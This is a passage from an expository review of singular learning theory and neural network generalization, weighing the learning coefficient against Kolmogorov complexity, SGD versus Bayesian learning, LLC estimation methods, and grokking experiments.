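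Murfet agreed that $\lambda$ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity is the cost of specifying a program from scratch, whereas $\lambda$ is the cost of refining an almost correct weight setting as more data arrives. He then separated two questions that people run together when they talk about the generalization puzzle. One is how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, and he thinks SLT comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. SLT does not answer that, but Murfet thinks it reduces the question to a narrower one through another of Watanabe's formulas:

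$$G(n) \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

$G(n)$ is the expected loss on new data of one weight setting drawn at random from the posterior after $n$ examples. $L_0$ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the predictions vary across the posterior. Why these three numbers are low for networks on natural data remains to be explained, and Murfet said he did not know much about that.

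Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Their views ended up close. Skalse called the polynomial example pathological and thought that low $\lambda$ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet acknowledged that he had met people who wrongly believed SLT had settled the second question.

Skalse's own explanation does not use $\lambda$ and resembles Erdil's count of weight settings per function. He argues that a network with random weights computes a given function with a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$, and that SGD behaves approximately like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues make a similar argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. When a reader asked Furman about that paper, he said he agreed completely that the parameter-function map is strongly biased towards simple functions. He had read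 the paper three years earlier and remembered great ideas and "okay" evidence, but he had doubts about its interpretation of the theory. The same reply contains his warning that "it's not as simple as" inferring a simplicity bias directly from a preference for a low LLC.

Skalse argues that if simple functions occupy exponentially more of weight space, SLT adds nothing to the explanation. Furman's case for the middle layer is the best answer available, because the share of weight space a function occupies doesn't depend on which implementation of it the learner has. But that answer matters only if the implementation affects what training finds next, which is a claim about gradient descent, not Bayesian learning.

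### Attempts to prove the link

Murfet has tried to connect $\lambda$ to programs by replacing the weights of a network with the code of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In *Simple versus Short* (2024), he gives the machine a small probability of misreading each symbol of the code. These probabilities vary continuously, so the noisy codes form a smooth space in which ordinary programs are special points. At such a point, $\lambda$ depends on how reading errors affect the output. Each symbol the machine uses adds at most ½ to $\lambda$, and unused symbols add nothing. Other things being equal, shorter programs therefore have lower $\lambda$, as premise 3 requires.

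But protecting a program against errors can also lower $\lambda$. If the program still gives the right output on every input after one misreading of a symbol, the loss grows as the third or a higher power of the error rate, and the symbol adds at most ⅓ to $\lambda$. If these contributions simply added up, a program with 130 protected symbols would have a $\lambda$ of about 43, lower than the 50 of a program with 100 unprotected ones, so longer code could count as simpler. Murfet does not know whether network training favors such error correction.

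In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) extend the correspondence by showing that two algorithms that make the same predictions can correspond to singularities with different geometries, so a Bayesian learner can favour one over the other. This is the closest result to a mathematical version of Furman's middle layer. But it holds for noisy Turing machine codes, and nobody has shown that the weights of an ordinary network behave like them.

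Bushnaq works with networks directly. He assumes a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weights. For any weight setting $w^*$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, the learner's total error on $n$ examples satisfies

$$\text{total error} \le \text{error of } f_{w^*} + n\varepsilon + \log_2\frac{V_{\text{prior}}}{V_\varepsilon(w^*)}$$

$V_{\text{prior}}$ is the volume of the whole region, and $V_\varepsilon(w^*)$ is the volume of settings whose predictions match those of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ on every possible input. The bound has the same form as Solomonoff's, with the logarithm of a volume in place of program length. Unlike Watanabe's theorems, it doesn't require the training and test data to come from the same source.

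The bound does not show that the volume term tracks program length. Bushnaq notes that his definition of a neural network is so broad that it includes families of polynomials. To show that the term does track program length, he would need to prove that a network can learn any efficient program with a volume term close to the program's length. He thinks this is false for networks in general but may hold for those that can simulate a universal computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. He tried to prove it for these networks and found it harder than expected.

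A proof does exist for a different measure of simplicity, the size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, so that they can run any program, and that store each weight with a fixed number of bits. The smallest total weight size, in units of the smallest nonzero weight, that suffices to compute a function approaches

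$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

as $K$ grows. A function with a million-bit program would need about 50,000 of the smallest nonzero weights. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight in a large network itself carries information. The theorem gives a reason why weight decay, the cause of grokking, might lead to short programs, although it covers only the best possible solution and not what training finds.

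Musat's results are less encouraging for arguments based on volume. He draws the weights of ever wider looped networks independently from a common distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small total weight become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. He leaves open whether the first case could still favour short programs, and notes that Mingard and colleagues reported positive results for networks without loops. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that training objectives with asymptotically optimal compression exist for transformers. But those objectives are new, so the proof does not show that ordinary training favours short programs.

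### Why real tasks would have simple solutions

Even if all of this works out, Furman still needs premise 5, that real tasks have simple solutions. His evidence for it begins with a classical theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli from 1989. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

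where $r$ measures the function's smoothness. With $r = 2$ and an error of 0.1, this is ten billion for 20 inputs, and for a million-pixel image it is a number with 500,000 digits. Networks classify images with vastly fewer parameters, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary.

Furman proposes that these functions are special because they are built up in steps. A network of moderate size can represent anything that a moderately sized logic circuit can compute. Some functions that a deep network represents compactly would require exponentially many neurons in a shallow one, and these tend to be computed step by step. He admits that many of these examples are artificial and that none of this proves his proposal.

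He leaves open why the world should be like this. He considers the question essentially the same as why the physical Church–Turing thesis holds, the thesis that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. He also agreed with Artemy that premise 5 needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on neural networks, such as Kolmogorov complexity. That measure still depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes $K$ by at most a constant, but Artemy pointed out that the constant matters more when the dataset is small. This might explain why architecture and data augmentation affect how well networks generalize, even though a universal preference for short programs would seem to make them unnecessary. If so, whether a real task counts as simple depends partly on the network learning it.

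## Whether gradient descent shares the preference, and what measurements show

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, so premise 4, that SGD shares the preference for degenerate solutions, needs a mechanism of its own.

### Furman's mechanism

In the replies beneath *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman derives the mechanism from the chain rule. Since the loss depends on the weights only through $f_w$, the slope of the mean squared error along a direction $v$ is

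$$\nabla_v L(w) = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_v f_w(x_i)$$

If $v$ is a degenerate direction, $\nabla_v f_w(x_i)$ is zero for every input, so each example contributes zero to the slope of the loss along $v$. The slope is therefore zero on any small batch as well as on the full dataset, and the randomness of the batches does not push the weights along $v$. Close to a degenerate point, the contributions are small instead of zero. Furman concludes that SGD "will find it hard to get unstuck from degeneracies".

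A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the model $f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2 x$ again has to learn $f(x) = x$, and both weights start at 0.001, close to the degenerate point at the origin. Each weight $\theta$ then grows at a rate of about $2\theta$. Measuring training time as the number of steps times the step size, the weights reach 0.5 after about 3 units. With a third weight, $f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2\theta_3 x$, the origin is more degenerate and the rate is only about $2\theta^2$, so reaching 0.5 takes about 500 units.

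In the example, the origin computes the zero function, which is the wrong answer, and SGD eventually leaves it. At a perfect solution the slope is zero in every direction, degenerate or not, so a vanishing gradient doesn't explain why SGD would end at one perfect solution rather than another. The mechanism does predict that SGD lingers at simple, partly correct solutions before it moves on to more complex ones. This would bias training towards simplicity if the network fits its data before it reaches the complex solutions. Furman speculates along similar lines that simpler programs may lie on the paths to more complex ones, so that gradient descent builds programs up step by step.

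The Bayesian preference comes from volume and involves no gradients, but Furman says that both mechanisms push in the same direction.

A commenter on Erdil's post had said they could see why SGD would end up in broad basins. But SLT makes the more specific prediction that learning concentrates at singular points, such as the centre of the cross, and the commenter saw nothing that would attract SGD to them. Furman's mechanism explains why SGD is slow to leave a degenerate region, but not why it would arrive in one.

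Noise could fill this gap, since weights that wander at random over a low-loss region spend more time where there is more room. But Furman doubts that noise is the main cause. He tentatively and "somewhat controversially" believes that both the success of training and its biases come from the shape of the average loss, though he does not give his reasons.

### Where the two learners part

Furman accepts that SGD and Bayesian learning differ substantially, at least in theory. His favourite example is a pseudorandom function, which a short program can compute but no efficient test can tell apart from a random function. SGD training runs in polynomial time, so if it could learn such a function from examples, it would provide an efficient test and break modern cryptography. A Bayesian learner would need little data to find the function, because some weight settings of a large enough network compute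 it, but the search would take a prohibitive amount of computing time.

Another example is sparse parity, where the answer is whether the number of 1s among $k$ particular bits, out of $n$, is even or odd. With $n = 50$ and $k = 10$, there are about 10 billion possible sets of bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so a Bayesian learner needs only a few dozen examples. A reader of Furman's post noted that networks learn parities in close to $n^k$ steps, which here is about $10^{17}$. The reader also recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine $k$ simple image classifications into one parity. Training stalled at about $k = 4$, but it worked up to $k = 20$ when the network also received the answers to the separate classifications.

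Parities and pseudorandom functions both have short programs, so SGD can't have a general ability to find the shortest program that fits. At most, it prefers simple programs among those it can reach through a series of improvements.

SGD also differs from Bayesian inference in that what it learns early affects what it learns later, while a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Furman cites work on "leap complexity", which studies how obstacles in a task produce this dependence on history.

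Furman guessed that the Bayesian account is "like 80% of the story" in reply to Artemy, the reader who had asked what counts as a program. Artemy had asked whether each function that fits the data gets a weight proportional to the probability that a network with random weights computes it. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was most of the story, and gave pseudorandom functions as a case where it fails. The 80% is an informal guess about this account of random weights, not an estimate of how well the learning coefficient predicts the generalization of networks trained by SGD.

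### SGD as diffusion

The most direct attempt to close the gap comes from Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss weight settings as the pores. If the process settles into a steady state, the probability of finding SGD at $w$ is, in suitable units,

$$p_{\text{SGD}}(w) \propto e^{-L_m(w)/D}$$

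where $L_m$ is the average loss on $m$ training examples and $D$ measures how fast the weights diffuse. In the Bayesian posterior, the corresponding factor is $e^{-mL_m(w)}$. Raising $p_{\text{SGD}}$ to the power $mD$ and multiplying by the prior therefore gives the posterior. Statisticians call two distributions related by such a power tempered versions of each other. For example, a power of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into odds of 9 to 1.

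The local learning coefficient enters through $D$:

$$D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}$$

Here $\xi$ is the length scale at which one observes the weights, and the spectral dimension $d_s$ measures how quickly SGD spreads to new weight settings.

The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, weights near a critical point of the loss, and noise that a single number can describe. It does not cover Adam, a widely used variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. The ICLR 2026 conference version of *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" and qualifies the steady state with "if it exists".

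The most important assumption for Furman's argument is that $\lambda$ is roughly constant within the region. Premise 4 compares regions with different values of $\lambda$, and the steady-state formula does not give the share of time SGD spends in each. A separate result in the same paper is closer to what Premise 4 needs. When the noise is equal in all free directions and there is no slope, the time SGD takes to leave a region is proportional to the region's low-loss volume, $\varepsilon^\lambda$. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 makes SGD stay 100 times longer, if the exits are equally easy to find. This is a version of Furman's stickiness, but it relies on the noise, which he considers secondary.

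Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the steady-state result on many identical small networks that learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and an approximate Bayesian sampler ended in each. SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did, but after tempering the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical). SGD's solutions also tended to have low LLCs. However, they chose $\xi$ by checking which values made the theory fit the observed SGD distribution, which weakens the match as evidence for the theory.

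They also tested the prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$, using image classifiers and language models with up to 33 million parameters. It held every time, but this is weak evidence about $\lambda$ because of how they calculated $d_s$. They fitted the distance the weights travel to $t^{a}$, where $t$ is training time, and set $d_s = 2\lambda a$. The prediction then reduces to $a \le \tfrac12$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In a language model with a million parameters, for instance, $a$ was 0.33, so the prediction would have held even with a badly wrong estimate of $\lambda$. The results show that the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, but not that degeneracy is the reason.

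### How to estimate the learning coefficient

For most networks nobody can calculate $\lambda$, so tests of premise 4 depend on estimates. The method of Lau and colleagues perturbs a trained network and measures how much its loss rises:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take many small steps, each combining the gradient on a batch of data, random noise, and a pull back towards $w^*$ that keeps the weights nearby.
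3. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Convert the average rise in loss into an estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The conversion follows from the volume law. If the volume within tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the volume density at excess loss $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The noise level in step 2 gives a setting with excess loss $\varepsilon$ a weight of $e^{-n\varepsilon/\log n}$, so the average excess loss is $\lambda\log n/n$. With 50,000 training examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 46 for $\lambda$.

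The estimate depends on settings that the researcher has to tune. Steps that are too large inflate it or make the sampler diverge, while steps that are too small bias it downwards. If the pull towards $w^*$ is too strong, the estimate reflects the pull more than the shape of the loss. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler moves to weights with a lower loss than the trained network.

### Tests against known values

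Deep linear networks offer a check on the estimates, because a 2024 theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact $\lambda$. Such a network only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, so it can compute only linear functions, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and gave many of their matrices a reduced rank. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across this range, including when SGD had to find the solution first. In their fuller account, Lau and colleagues list 545 experiments, 54 of them at the largest size, and note that the sampler diverged in some.

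This is good evidence that the estimation method works, but it does not show whether a low LLC predicts generalization. It also doesn't establish how accurate the estimates are for nonlinear networks, because there are no theoretical values to compare them with. Furman and Lau could check only whether those estimates were consistent. In a small nonlinear network, their method agreed with a slower one that uses the whole dataset at every step. With suitable adjustments to the sampler, the estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled adjacent layers without changing the network's function. Some older measures of flatness fail this test.

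*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports further checks. For products of two matrices of rank $r$, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the theoretical learning coefficient is $100r - 0.5r^2$. Lakkapragada obtained $87.3r - 0.43r^2$ plus a constant. This curve has the right shape, but its $r$ and $r^2$ terms are about 13% and 14% too small.

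His estimates for polynomials also came out below the theoretical value of half the degree. A likelier cause than the one he suggested, that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equal, is that some coefficients barely affect the loss. Two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, but at $x = 0.5$ the term $x^{100}$ is less than $10^{-30}$, so its coefficient can vary enormously without detectably changing the loss. The estimator counts that coefficient as free to vary, although in the theorem's limit it is not. Vaintrob criticizes this gap between the theory and realistic amounts of data. For predicting what a network does with limited data, the lower number may well be more useful.

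### What happens to the LLC during training

Furman and Lau also followed deep linear networks through training from very small initial weights. The networks passed near a series of saddle points, where the loss is flat but not minimal, and computed a linear map of higher rank after each one. Every drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. Furman's mechanism predicts this order, with simple solutions first, but the experiment shows only that the LLC changes when the network's behaviour does.

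*Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers* (Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) matched changes in the LLC curves of small language models to the appearance of new linguistic abilities, and used the curves to study when particular circuits start to form. This also links the LLC to the timing of changes inside a network, but doesn't test whether networks with a lower LLC generalize better.

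Grokking is more revealing because training accuracy stays the same while generalization changes. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53. Each network had 1,024 hidden neurons that square their input, and the team averaged the results over 100 random starts. After the networks had memorized the training pairs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed sharply. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so it could not simply have reflected the test results.

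The LLC thus falls during grokking but rises in deep linear networks, and the free energy formula allows for both. As a deep linear network trains, its fit improves enough to outweigh the added complexity. A grokking network already fits its training data, so it can lower its free energy only by becoming simpler.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss, a conventional measure of sharpness. It moved with the LLC until the end of grokking. Afterwards the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose, so the two measure different things. But accuracy had levelled off by then, so the divergence can't show which is the better guide to generalization.

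They interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a high $\lambda$ to a generalizing region with a low one, and they derive formulas for both. With $p$ the modulus and $K$ the number of hidden neurons,

$$\tfrac12 p(2p-1) \le \lambda_{\text{memorizing}} \le \tfrac12 pK, \qquad \lambda_{\text{generalizing}} = \tfrac12 K(3p-1)$$

For the network in the experiment, the formulas give a $\lambda$ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for the generalizing one, which is the opposite of the order their interpretation requires. The comparison is not quite fair, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out part of the network. The generalizing formula also assumes every neuron contributes something distinct, and Cullen and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ is lower if fewer do. With about 340 distinct neurons,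 $\lambda$ would drop below the top of the memorizing range. So far, the evidence that the generalizing solution is more degenerate comes from the measured curves, not the formulas.

The curves show that the LLC and generalization change together within a run. Cullen and colleagues did not use the LLC to forecast which runs would grok, or when, and they say that a complete theoretical link between Bayesian concentration and SGD is still missing. Lakkapragada tried to explain the timing by testing whether the delay depended exponentially on the change in free energy. He trained 500 networks on the same task, and 168 of them grokked. The relationship had the expected direction, but the free energy change explained little of the variation in the delay (the $R^2$ was low). In a second kind of toy network, even the direction depended on how he detected the transitions. He took the idea from chemistry,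 where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states and not just on the difference in their energy. He leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

### Whether a lower LLC goes with better generalization

Lau and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on this question. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied one training setting at a time, with five random starts for each value. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, from 0 to 0.9. Most of the networks reached nearly the same training loss, close to zero, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each produced a lower LLC and higher test accuracy.

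Because this result compares finished networks that fit the training data about equally well, it goes beyond showing that the LLC changes when behaviour does. It also matches what Furman's argument predicts for ordinary SGD on real images. But it is a correlation, and each training setting could affect the LLC and the accuracy through separate mechanisms. A stricter test would check whether the LLC predicts which of many networks trained with identical settings generalizes best. According to the paper, it is unknown whether the connection between the learning coefficient and generalization holds outside Bayesian learning.

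The result also makes Furman's view of noise harder to defend. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, and higher learning rates amplify the noise. If the bias towards degenerate solutions came only from the shape of the average loss, batch size should not have such a clear effect on the LLC.

Comparisons between architectures are less encouraging. In the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, the final LLC grew in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width eventually generalized. Lakkapragada mentions in a footnote that, on a sine-wave fitting task, a wide network that had memorized the data had a lower LLC than a model that was built from sine and cosine functions and did generalize. The wide network's many redundant weights made it highly degenerate even though it hadn't learned the pattern.
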